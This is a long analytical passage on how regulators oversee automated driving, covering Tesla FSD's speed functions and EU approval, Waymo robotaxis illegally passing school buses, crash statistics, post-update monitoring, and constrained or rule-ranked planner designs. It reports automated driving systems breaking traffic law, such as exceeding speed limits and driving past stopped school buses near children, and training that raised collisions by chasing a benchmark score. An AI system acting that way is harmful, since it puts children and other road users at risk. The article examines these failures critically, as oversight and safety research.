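| 50 km/h | 1 | 14 m | 28 m | 0 |
| 55 km/h | 1.21 | 17 m | 32 m | 28 km/h |
| 75 km/h | 2.25 | 31 m | 52 m | 66 km/h |

If a child steps out just far enough ahead for a car driving at the 50 km/h limit to stop in time, a car doing 55 km/h hits the child at 28 km/h. Driving 10% over the limit is therefore meaningfully more dangerous than driving at it, though far less dangerous than driving 50% over.

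By the World Health Organization's rule of thumb, a 1% rise in average speed leads to about 4% more fatal crashes. This fits the "power model" of the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson, in which fatal crashes rise with roughly the fourth power of average speed. In that model, a 10% rise in speed leads to 46% more fatal crashes, and a 50% rise leads to five times as many. Later work by Rune Elvik in Norway suggests a lower power, around three, for deaths on town streets. The same rises in speed would then lead to 33% more deaths and about 3.4 times as many. These figures describe human-driven traffic as a whole and are based mostly on modest changes in speed, so those for a 50% rise are rough extrapolations.

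In exchange, the driver saves a little time. Ignoring stops at traffic lights, a 5 km trip takes six minutes at a steady 50 km/h. Driving at 55 km/h saves 33 seconds, and driving at 75 km/h saves two minutes.

### From the Dutch approval to the EU vote

On 15 April, five days after the approval, an investigator at the Swedish Transport Agency wrote in an email that he was "quite surprised" to learn that Tesla let FSD exceed the speed limit, Electrek reports. On 30 April the Swedish Transport Administration, a separate body, wrote to the EU committee that letting automated systems routinely break speed limits could undermine both the law and the safety benefits of automation. It recommended a vote against FSD unless Tesla removed the function, a condition that a cut to 10% doesn't meet. The Transport Agency, which casts Sweden's vote, was still working out its position in June.

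Several other countries recognised the Dutch approval without waiting for the vote. Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium had done so by mid-June. An Estonian official told Reuters that speeding remained a concern but that the driver was ultimately responsible. Estonia had not yet decided how it would vote. According to Jakobi, twelve EU states had recognised the approval by early December. Italy was the most recent, and Germany was not among them.

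Finland was more hesitant, although Traficom's overall view of the system was positive and it thought FSD often makes safer decisions than a human driver. In June it was examining, among other things, how FSD overtakes on two-way roads with bends and hills, because Tesla warns in its manual that the system doesn't work optimally on sharply curving roads. Traficom also worried about the offset, which it wrote "enables intentional speeding". Because speeding is very common in Finland, it expected drivers to use the offset that way often.

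France and Germany had the most power to change the system. Together they have about a third of the EU's population, so if both had voted no, nearly every other country would have had to vote yes for the system to be approved. Germany called the name "Full Self-Driving" misleading. In October, Tesla changed the name to Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe but kept the old one in the United States (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*). France raised concerns about speed and driver monitoring. It at first said it would oppose the system in its existing form, then announced its own tests in September.

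In early November, RDW approved the lower offset along with other changes. Drivers must now hold the wheel above 130 km/h, and the car warns them sooner if they stop paying attention. Afonso describes the 10% as a cap on how far the software can exceed speed limits, which would cover both speed functions, but Reuters describes it as a cap on Speed Offset. If Reuters is right, Contextual Max Speed could still take a car more than 10% over the limit in fast traffic.

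The Netherlands sent the Commission a revised list of changes on 10 November. Later that month the Commission moved the committee's meeting to 15 December (The Star, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*, 2026). Jakobi writes that, according to a Commission letter, everyone involved thought the system still needed technical changes before an EU-wide release. On 4 December the French transport minister said that France would vote in favour (Claims Journal, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*, 2026). France's support makes approval much more likely, but not certain.

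### The case for keeping up with traffic

Tesla argues that a car which keeps strictly to the limit can disrupt traffic when everyone else is speeding. The argument has some merit, because one slow car on a busy dual carriageway makes others brake, change lanes and tailgate, all of which carry some risk.

To support the argument, Tesla randomly sampled 708 moments when an FSD test car in Europe was exceeding the speed limit it had detected and at least one other vehicle was travelling in the same direction. Tesla then dropped the slowest cases, which left 680. In 98% of these, the FSD car was going no faster than the median speed of the vehicles around it, and it was never faster than the fastest of them.

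The sample can't support much more than that. A car can't go faster than the one in front for long, so most cars in traffic would do well on this comparison, including those of habitual speeders. Tesla left out empty roads, where nobody is waiting behind and speeding benefits only the people in the car. It also measured speed against the detected limit, not the posted one, so some of these cars may have been driving legally. The study covers only cases where the car raised its own maximum, so it offers no evidence about drivers who choose an offset, which works as well on an empty street at night as in traffic.

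The argument also depends on the road. In a 30 km/h zone with one lane each way, a car driving at 30 keeps the cars behind it to 30 as well. That is the purpose of the limit, though the car's owner may find it embarrassing.

Tesla's account of how it trains FSD gives some reason to doubt the earlier suggestion that the cars learned to speed by copying ordinary drivers. Tesla says the model imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans". For Europe, trained operators recorded about two million miles (3.1 million km) of manual driving as training data. Tesla doesn't say how fast they drove, but if they kept to the limits, the speeding probably comes more from the two speed functions than from imitation.

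### Whether the driver's responsibility is enough

RDW and Tesla both hold the driver responsible, and Tesla's manual includes the car's speed in that responsibility. On this view, Speed Offset is no different from cruise control, which has always let people set an illegal speed. Traficom makes the same comparison. Tesla seems to have agreed, since it requested a speed exemption only for when the car chooses the speed, and none of its five requests mentions an offset set by the driver.

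The road-safety organisation ETSC considers Speed Offset a breach of UN and EU rules, and in September it called on governments to reject both functions. In its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised*, ETSC objects that a driver can set the system, "by design", to help break the speed limit.

An offset differs from cruise control in that the driver chooses it for every road on the trip, not just the road ahead. The car then applies it at each new speed limit sign, including the one outside a school. The offset resets at each start, so the driver at least has to decide again on every journey whether to speed.

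The argument that the driver is responsible is even weaker as a defence of Contextual Max Speed, because the driver does not choose any particular speed. He has to notice that the car has raised its own maximum and then overrule it, perhaps while the display shows the wrong limit. Traficom points out that a driver with his hands off the wheel needs an extra step to take over, and that the wheel may be turning as he reaches for it.

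It is also unclear how well drivers supervise FSD. Tesla reports that in North America, 2.5% of 513 million lane changes with FSD, or nearly 13 million, came within seven seconds of a warning to the driver. Tesla presents this small share as a sign that drivers are attentive. Despite the number of such lane changes, Tesla asked for permission to let the car start manoeuvres in the same circumstances.

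### The dispute over Tesla's figures

Tesla's strongest reply would be that cars with FSD crash less, whatever speed they drive at, but this is disputed.

*Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Star, describes two faults in statistics that Tesla showed to officials. Tesla compared its crash rate with a US rate for all vehicles, which included much less severe accidents. It also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is far older than the average Tesla and lacks many newer safety features. Norway's Public Roads Administration called the company's statistics "self-produced", according to newmobility.news.

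On its dashboard, Tesla uses a better comparison, with Teslas that have modern safety features and that people drive themselves. In North America, FSD had between 40% and 69% fewer major collisions than those cars, depending on the type of road. But Tesla also compares FSD in North America with manually driven Teslas in Europe, and most of the advantage disappears. These are major collisions per million miles in 2025:

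| Type of road | Manual driving, Europe | FSD, North America | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 0.117 | 0.118 | None |
| Main roads | 0.252 | 0.144 | 43% lower |
| Busier local roads | 0.454 | 0.383 | 16% lower |
| Minor local streets | 0.619 | 0.597 | 4% lower |

The 4% could easily be due to chance, and most 30 km/h zones are on minor local streets. The comparison is somewhat unfair to FSD, because manually driven Teslas have around 40% fewer major collisions in Europe than in North America. FSD would probably crash less in Europe too, though nobody knows how much less.

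Tesla's own test driving in Europe isn't enough to answer that. Its engineers drove about a million miles there with FSD and had no collisions that Tesla attributes to the system. On the same mix of roads, manually driven Teslas in Europe would have about 0.25 major collisions per million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as those cars would have a 78% chance (e^(−0.25)) of driving that distance without a major collision.

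Seven traffic-safety researchers who examined Tesla's methods for Reuters also thought the sample was too small. Claims Journal's *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026) reports that they also criticized Tesla for comparing its own professional drivers with ordinary owners, and for making up for the lack of crashes by counting things like honking, use of indicators and hard braking. The researchers consider honking and indicator use poor signs of danger. They consider hard braking a better one, but its relation to crashes is still not well established. All seven said the European study contains no evidence that FSD prevents fatal crashes.

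Tesla also reports more than 230,000 "scenario tests" on fixed routes in six European cities, with a pass rate above 99%. A car passed if its safety driver didn't have to step in. The 24 categories include school zones and digital speed signs, but none covers keeping to an ordinary posted limit. Driving at 44 km/h past a 30 sign would count against FSD only if it happened in a listed situation and the safety driver chose to intervene. This may explain how FSD could pass 99.5% of its school-zone tests and still speed on more than half of the 30 km/h stretches that johanna.be drove.

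RDW responds to such criticism by saying that it spent more than a year and a half examining and testing FSD itself. The same Reuters investigation found that Tesla had repeatedly pressed RDW to make the examination less intensive and had some success in setting its terms. Five experts who read the emails questioned RDW's impartiality. RDW replied that it assesses every maker "objectively and independently" and that contact with manufacturers is routine. The point about contact is true, but it only partly answers the criticism. Gouweleeuw and Mostert recommend close collaboration with the manufacturer, and it is hard to see how anyone could assess an end-to-end system without it.

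The reply answers the charge that RDW simply believed Tesla's statistics. But tests like RDW's can show how a car behaves without showing how often it crashes, so they don't fill the gap the researchers found. ETSC maintains that no public evidence supports RDW's statement that correct use of FSD makes roads safer.

### What RDW saw and accepted

Tesla described the speeding in its type-approval application, and RDW approved a system that could do it, so neither a hidden objective nor a gap in the tests is needed to explain the approval. The offset came down from 50% to 10% because other governments objected. There is no obvious technical reason to stop at 10%, so the figure looks like a compromise.

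Article 39 contains a standard that could have blocked the speed exemption. The new technology must be at least as safe as "the requirements in respect of which an exemption is sought". On a strict reading, this means comparing a car that may exceed the detected limit with the same car held to that limit, and it is hard to see how the first would be safer, except where it has misread the limit. The standard can also be read loosely, as a comparison of the whole system with ordinary driving, in which case a car could be allowed to speed because it is good at something else, such as changing lanes. Tesla's evidence fits the loose reading. Tesla cites its general crash studies in support of all five exemptions, and the only study it adds for speed is the comparison with surrounding traffic, which doesn't cover crashes.

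ETSC also objects, in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026), that an unelected committee may settle the matter behind closed doors based on one country's approval. Public discussion of changes to the ordinary rules begins only after an approval, according to Gouweleeuw and Mostert. Traficom expects those changes to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the technology that Tesla now needs an exemption for. If the new rules keep the speed functions, other carmakers will be able to offer them too.

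## What happens after approval

The authority approves a car with a particular version of its software, which the maker may replace within weeks. An update can make the car safer, as when Tesla cut its speed offset in November, but it can also change the driving in ways nobody intended.

### When an update needs fresh approval

UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, governs updates in countries that use type approval. An authority first audits the maker's procedures for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The maker then handles each update as follows:

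1. It records what the update changes and which vehicles will receive it.
2. It assesses whether the update affects anything that a type approval covers, or adds or alters functions.
3. If the approval is unaffected, it can release the update and keep the records for inspectors.
4. Otherwise it must go back to the authority, which can extend the existing approval on the strength of the documents, order more tests or require a new approval.

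The software identification number on the certificate changes with the approved software, so an inspector can check whether a car is running a version the authority knows about.

In the second step, the maker is the first to judge whether an update changes the approved driving. Suppose an engineer raises the planner's weight on progress by 5%. The car has the same functions as before and may still meet every numerical limit in its approval, but it now pulls out into slightly smaller gaps. One maker might treat this as routine tuning and another as a change to the approved driving. The judgement is harder for an end-to-end system, because retraining can alter nearly all its parameters at once and the maker has to test the car to find out how its driving changed. But if an authority re-examined every retrained model, it would also delay urgent safety fixes.

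In the United States, no federal authority has to approve an update, whether for driver assistance or for an ADS.

### How regulators hear about problems

In Europe, makers must report serious incidents and send the authority regular summaries as part of in-service monitoring. The United States relies mainly on crash reports. Under a standing order from 2021, companies must tell NHTSA about crashes involving an automated driving system, including many minor ones, and about the more serious crashes involving driver assistance. On 23 January 2026, for example, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. The child had minor injuries, and the agency opened an investigation.

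According to School Bus Fleet, safety advocates complain that a federal rollback of transparency has made it harder to see how often self-driving cars crash. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy defended the rollback as a way to boost competitiveness. But even complete crash reports would not include a robotaxi that ran a red light without hitting anyone.

If a maker or NHTSA finds a safety defect, the maker must recall the vehicles and fix them for free. Software fixes usually arrive over the internet. NHTSA doesn't have to approve a fix first, but it can open a "recall query" if it later doubts that the fix worked.

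A company that owns its whole fleet can also restrict where the cars drive until a fix is ready, and Waymo did this twice in 2026. After finding that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened their weather limits while it worked on a permanent fix, according to a recall letter from NHTSA. It also restricted freeway driving because the software had either failed to recognise construction zones or wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards around them, according to NHTSA's recall report. Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June and returning them to freeways on 25 June, according to a later version of that report.

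### Waymo and the school buses

In most of the United States, drivers must stop and wait for a school bus that has stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off, and past its stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. In its opening notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA reasoned that there had probably been other such incidents, since Waymo's automated driving system was covering about two million miles (3.2 million km) a week.

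Waymo's engineers were already investigating a rise in how often its cars passed buses with the stop arm out, and in October they found a cause. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a company committee decided on 30 October to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule. The fix reached the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November.

*Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter of 20 November from the Austin Independent School District in Texas, reports that Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses 19 times since the start of the school year, about 1.5 times a week. In one case, a Waymo drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five of the 19 passes came after 5 November, when Waymo had written to assure the district that updates were in place.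 Some of the cars involved may not have had the update yet, because the rollout had only just begun, but in that case Waymo's assurance was premature.

The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo agreed to a recall but refused to suspend service, saying its recent fixes were sufficient. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. The filing lists 12 citations linked to the defect and no collisions.

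The cars kept illegally passing school buses, and Austin had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. That was five more in eight weeks, or about one per school week after allowing for the holidays. The NTSB began its own investigation in January and later added an incident from 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

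On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency will examine whether Waymo's fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to the Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). It opened the query mainly because most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete.

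This looks bad for the fix, but the fix may still have helped. The faulty software had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. If a fleet had 20 incidents in the two months before a fix and 30 in the next eight months of school, most would have come after the fix, even though the monthly rate fell from 10 to under 4. Nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can calculate the real rates, because the total is marked confidential in NHTSA's filing, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out.

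Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March, as *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports. If true, this is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation. Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026) reports that in January Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that he was confident the company's cars were safer around school buses than human drivers.

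### Why the cars drove on

Nobody has established that Waymo's cars passed school buses because they put efficiency before safety. The cause Waymo has given for the incidents before the fix is fairly close to that, but the cause of the later incidents is mostly unknown.

Waymo designed its ADS to keep out of the way of certain "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. This feature caused no such trouble until the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the ADS sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to clear the way.

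The car's prediction was wrong, and the failure was incompetence by the perfect-information test, because a car that knew it was blocking nobody would have stayed stopped. But according to the recall report, the fixed software no longer puts getting out of other vehicles' way ahead of staying stopped for a school bus, so the old software did, at least in some circumstances. A car that really was blocking the bus might have driven past the stop arm even with perfect predictions. This is a kind of preference for traffic flow, but it was meant as a courtesy to buses, and nothing in the report suggests that the car was trying to shorten its own trip.

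The August release also shows how hard it is to judge an update in advance. Engineers changed the prediction software, but the dangerous behaviour came from a planning feature that was already there. A maker following Regulation 156 could have examined the release in good faith and concluded that it did not change the approved behaviour around school buses.

A remote employee contributed to at least one incident after the fix. Waymo's cars can ask "remote assistance" staff for information or advice, though the staff don't steer. On 12 January 2026, shortly before 8 a.m., an empty Waymo in Austin came towards a stopped school bus on a road with no central divider. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes what happened:

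- the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop;
- three cars passed the bus in the lane next to it;
- the Waymo asked remote assistance, "is this a school bus with active signals?";
- a fourth car passed the bus;
- an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No";
- the Waymo drove past the bus, and the car behind it followed.

The agent was wrong, because the lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The car had behaved better than four human drivers until the agent gave it bad advice. Still, Waymo designed a system in which one mistaken answer could send a car past a school bus. The NTSB has not yet said what the agent could see or why the car needed the agent's input. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) had asked about the role of remote staff five weeks earlier. School Bus Fleet reports that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how robotaxi companies use remote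 staff.

The other incidents after the fix could have involved more wrong answers, a failure to see the lights, or part of the original fault that remained. Koopman writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully address the problem. He expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, so it would come out in 2027 at the earliest.

### Waymo's crash record

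Waymo's overall safety figures are very good. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) with no one at the wheel, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes per million miles with an estimate for human drivers in the same places:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
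| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

That comes to 841 fewer crashes with injuries over the whole distance. In the worst category, Waymo had about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out of Arguments* reports that an earlier peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer with pedestrians.

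Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, regardless of who was at fault. For human drivers, it uses police records of crashes involving passenger vehicles, excluding those on freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

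Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has already mapped. The distance is also still too short to say much about deaths. At the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, and with so few, any difference could easily be luck.

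The benchmark is also an average that includes drunk, exhausted and reckless drivers, often in old cars. The new UN rules set a higher standard by requiring a car to be at least as safe as a competent and careful driver, and Waymo's figures don't measure that. The benchmark also varies widely between cities. Human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, while Waymo's rates are 0.67 and 0.86. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles, mostly because the human figures differ.

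None of this comes close to explaining an 82% difference. Waymo employees do much of this research, but the company publishes a list of the crash reports it uses so that others can repeat the analysis. The more relevant limitation here is that Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed. The comparison is fair because police records treat human drivers the same way. But if a robotaxi forces its way into a gap and the driver behind swerves into a third car, the crash doesn't count against the robotaxi.

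### How a safer fleet can keep breaking one rule

Most injury crashes have little to do with school buses. Waymo's biggest advantage over human drivers is in crashes between vehicles at junctions, where it had 15 crashes with injuries, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers. An automated driver that is never drunk and monitors every direction will avoid most of those crashes, whether or not it responds correctly to a school bus's stop arm.

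Illegal passes also rarely end in a collision, so they hardly affect the crash rate. Waymo's cars drove 21 million miles in Austin and, at the published rate, had about 11 injury crashes, compared with about 68 for human drivers. If one illegal pass in 1,000 injured a child, the 24 passes that Austin had counted by mid-January would add an expected 0.024 crashes to those 11. Ten times as many passes would add 0.24, which would still barely change the crash rate.

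Human drivers break this rule too. Austin's school district has reported thousands of stop-arm violations in a school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. But Austin has far more human drivers than robotaxis, so comparing the totals can't establish which pass stopped buses more often. That also depends on how many stopped buses Waymo's cars met. If they met 2,400, they passed one in 100, which would be alarming, but if they met 240,000, they passed one in 10,000. NHTSA asked Waymo for this number in December 2025. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass buses before it decided on the recall, so the company may well have evidence for Peña's claim, but the claim would be more convincing if outsiders could see that evidence.

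Waymo's cars also share their software, so the same fault can appear in Atlanta and Austin in the same week, but one good update can remove it everywhere. By contrast, a $300 ticket for passing a bus may make the driver who gets it more careful, but it doesn't change how other drivers behave. Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet to 20,000, according to reports cited by Claims Journal. At that size, a fault that now causes one incident a week would cause about five.

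If a fleet prevents hundreds of injuries, that is a good reason to keep it on the road despite a few illegal passes of school buses. It is a weaker reason to refuse Austin's request, which covered about eight hours on school days. The fault should still be fixed, because children getting off a bus are owed the protection of the stop arm however well the cars drive at junctions.

### What to measure besides crashes

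Crash rates take too long to reveal a gradual drift towards riskier driving. Waymo's fleet drove roughly 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, or about 4 million a week. Suppose an update made injury crashes 20% more common. Even if the old rate were known exactly, the fleet would have to drive about 310 million miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. That would take a year and a half, and Waymo would have changed the software several times by then. Comparing Waymo with human drivers would take even longer to reveal a problem, because its injury rate could double and still be 64% below theirs.

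Changes in driving habits can be detected much sooner. Suppose a fleet's cars turn across oncoming traffic when the next car is 6 seconds away on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and an update cuts the average to 5.8 seconds. Comparing about 900 turns from before the update with 900 from after it would give the same 80% chance of detecting the change. A fleet of 3,000 cars could make that many turns within a day.

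Several measures could reveal such a drift, though each has an innocent explanation to rule out:

| Measure | Sign of riskier driving | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gap the car accepts when it turns or merges | Smaller gaps | Busier roads |
| Braking by the driver behind after the car pulls in | More hard braking | Inattentive drivers |
| Room left for cyclists | Closer passes | Narrower streets |
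| Speed past parked cars or in fog | Less slowing down | Better sensors |
| Illegal passes per stopped school bus | A higher rate | Better detection of violations |
| Wrong answers from remote staff | More of them | Harder questions |

Engineers also measure "post-encroachment time", the number of seconds between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there. If a car crosses a spot on a crosswalk half a second after a pedestrian leaves it, there is no collision to report and the car may never have braked, but a rise in such events would still be a warning.

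To tell a preference for efficiency from an ordinary fault, a regulator would also need to know how much time the car saved. If an update makes gaps smaller and trips shorter across many kinds of junction, it has probably shifted the software towards efficiency. A mapping or prediction error is more likely if the gaps shrink at only one junction and trips take as long as before. The maker could run the old and new versions through the same recorded situations to hold traffic and weather constant, though the other vehicles in a recording can't react to the car.

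Counts of hard braking can mislead, because a car that brakes hard for a child has done the right thing. Averages can also hide a few terrible decisions among thousands of good ones, so the closest 1% of passes may be more informative than the typical one.

The data is also hard to get. Austin's violations came to light largely because the school buses carry cameras that record any vehicle passing the stop arm. Most cyclists have no cameras, and usually only the maker knows how close its cars came to them. A regulator that wants this information will have to require makers to report it, preferably in full. If makers had to report only passes closer than 1 metre, they could tune their cars to leave 1.05 metres, and the reports would show an improvement even though cyclists had no more room than before.

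## Designs that put safety ahead of progress

When a planner adds up weighted terms, a large enough gain in progress can outweigh almost any danger. Engineers can prevent this in training, by setting a limit on harm, or in planning, by ranking the rules so that saving time never outweighs safety. They can also leave the planner unchanged and add a separate safety layer that can override it.

### A ceiling on harm

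Constrained learning takes harm out of the sum and gives it a limit:

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the model's policy (what it does in each situation), R(π) is its average reward for things like progress and comfort, C(π) is the expected harm, and d is the ceiling on that harm. A developer can set d in ordinary terms, such as "the car may leave the road in at most 1% of scenes", without working out how many points to deduct for a departure.

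Training usually enforces the ceiling through a penalty that adjusts itself:

L = R(π) − λ × (C(π) − d)

The training program changes the model to raise L, and after each round it also changes the multiplier λ. It raises λ if harm is above the ceiling and lowers it if harm is below. Suppose the ceiling is 1%, the car leaves the road in 3% of scenes, and the program changes λ by 10 times the excess. Then λ rises by 10 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 0.2 after that round, and it keeps rising in later rounds until the car leaves the road in no more than 1% of scenes.

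This design still uses a weight, λ, but training sets it. Below the ceiling, the system can still take more risk to make more progress, and training tends to use up the risk allowed. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, using a toy world where an agent crosses a grid with lava on some squares. They allowed the agent to touch lava in 1% of cases. Under their preferred method, the rate drifted up towards that limit because λ fell whenever the rate was below it.

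A car that drives perfectly on 99 streets but dangerously past one school may still stay under its ceiling for average risk. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes a method that gives each situation its own multiplier, so safe driving in one can't offset dangerous driving in another.

Girgis and colleagues also applied ceilings to a driving model built from a vision-language model, which takes in images and text. They capped at-fault collisions, leaving the road and driving in the wrong direction at 1% each, and tested the model on difficult scenes from the second version of NAVSIM.

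| Training | Scenes without an at-fault collision | Scenes without leaving the road | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 83.6 |
| Benchmark score as the reward | 89.7% | 80.0% | 94.4 |
| Equally weighted sum | 89.1% | 62.5% | 96.8 |
| Ceilings, new method | 95.7% | 92.8% | 79.6 |
| Ceilings, older method | 98.6% | 89.1% | 72.1 |

The benchmark score drops to zero after a collision, yet training on it more than doubled the collisions, much as Ye and colleagues found with the first version. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the zero, because a plan that breaks one rule gets the same score whether it was otherwise good or bad, which leaves the model little to learn from. Ceilings worked much better, though the cars made somewhat less progress. Still, neither method brought collisions and road departures down to 1% together, and the new method's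 collision rate was 14.7% on a set of harder, synthetic scenes.

Enforcement of safety limits can fail for technical reasons. One training method compares several plans for the same scene and rescales their scores. If the program adds rewards and penalties together before rescaling, changing the multiplier on one penalty alters the effective weight of everything else. In one such run, the multiplier for staying on the road nearly reached its maximum, but the car still left the road more often than the target allowed, while its progress kept rising. *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) reports that training can also swing back and forth without settling if a multiplier grows too fast.

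Constrained learning also has few crashes to learn from. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, note that a simulator typically records a cost only when a collision happens, which gives no advance warning. They added scores from a vision-language model, hoping to supply that warning. In the densest simulated traffic, the catastrophe rate fell from 31.6% to 19.4%, but they found no evidence that the scores anticipated collisions, so it is unclear why the method helped.

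### Ranking the rules

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) introduced "rulebooks", which the self-driving company nuTonomy used to specify its cars' behaviour. A rulebook ranks rules and scores how badly a plan violates each one. For example, a car that strays 1 metre over a lane divider might score 1 metre against the rule on staying in lane, as *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains. In the strictest version, the planner compares plans on the top rule and looks at the next rule only if they tie. This method is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way.

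Suppose a cyclist has stopped in the lane to fix a chain, and the road has a solid centre line that the car may not cross. These are invented violation scores for three plans:

| Rule, highest first | Wait | Squeeze past inside the lane | Cross the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't hit anyone | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave the cyclist 1.5 m | 0 | 0.7 m short | 0 |
| Don't cross a solid line | 0 | 0 | 1 m over |
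| Avoid delay | 60 s | 0 s | 3 s |

All three plans tie on the top rule. The rule on the cyclist's clearance rules out squeezing past, and the solid-line rule below it rules out crossing the line, so the car waits. If the designer ranks delay above the solid line, the car crosses the line instead. Under either ranking it never squeezes past, even if the cyclist holds it up for an hour, whereas a weighted sum would allow it to squeeze past if the delay were long enough. If a van is coming the other way, crossing would cause a collision, so the car waits under both rankings.

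A drawback of the second ranking is that the car would also cross a solid line to save one second. The designer could count only delays beyond 30 seconds, but someone would have to choose that threshold.

*Lexicographic Descent* (2024) tried a similar ranking on traffic recorded by Waymo. Reaching the destination ranked above staying in lane, so a simulated car stuck behind a traffic jam moved into the free lane and passed. An older method, given the same ranking and the same number of computing steps, left the car behind the jam. A regulator who knew only the ranking could not have predicted what the car would do.

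A more basic difficulty with strict ranking is that a planner that puts collision risk first and recognises only exact ties will never move the car from its parking space, because driving always carries some risk of a collision and staying parked carries almost none. Planners therefore need to treat small differences as ties. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, round each violation score to one of a limited number of steps, then join the scores into one number, with the most important rule's score first. Dates written as 20261205 work the same way, since a later year outweighs any difference in months. If two plans round to the same step on the top rule, they count as equal on that rule and the next rule decides between them.

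In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) applied ranking to an end-to-end model that drives by camera and laser scanner. They ranked safety first, followed by risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort, and tested the car at simulated junctions without traffic lights. In the densest traffic, it collided in 35.3% of runs, compared with 53.8% for a similar model trained on a weighted sum. It also completed more of the route on average (68.8% against 55.8%), partly because a car that has crashed stops making progress.

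Much of this gain depended on the tolerance for ties, which, like the weights, someone had to choose. With a tolerance twice as large, the ranked model collided in 51.2% of runs, hardly better than the weighted sum. Still, ranking seems to work better than a bigger crash penalty. In *LexiSafe* (2026), which used a different driving simulator, raising the weight on crashes did not reliably reduce violations, but ranking crashes first kept violations within the limit.

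### A layer that can overrule the planner

A safety layer checks the planner's chosen action and intervenes if that action would break a fixed condition. The emergency braking that Uber had switched off in Tempe was a simple safety layer. The best-known design for automated driving is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance technology.

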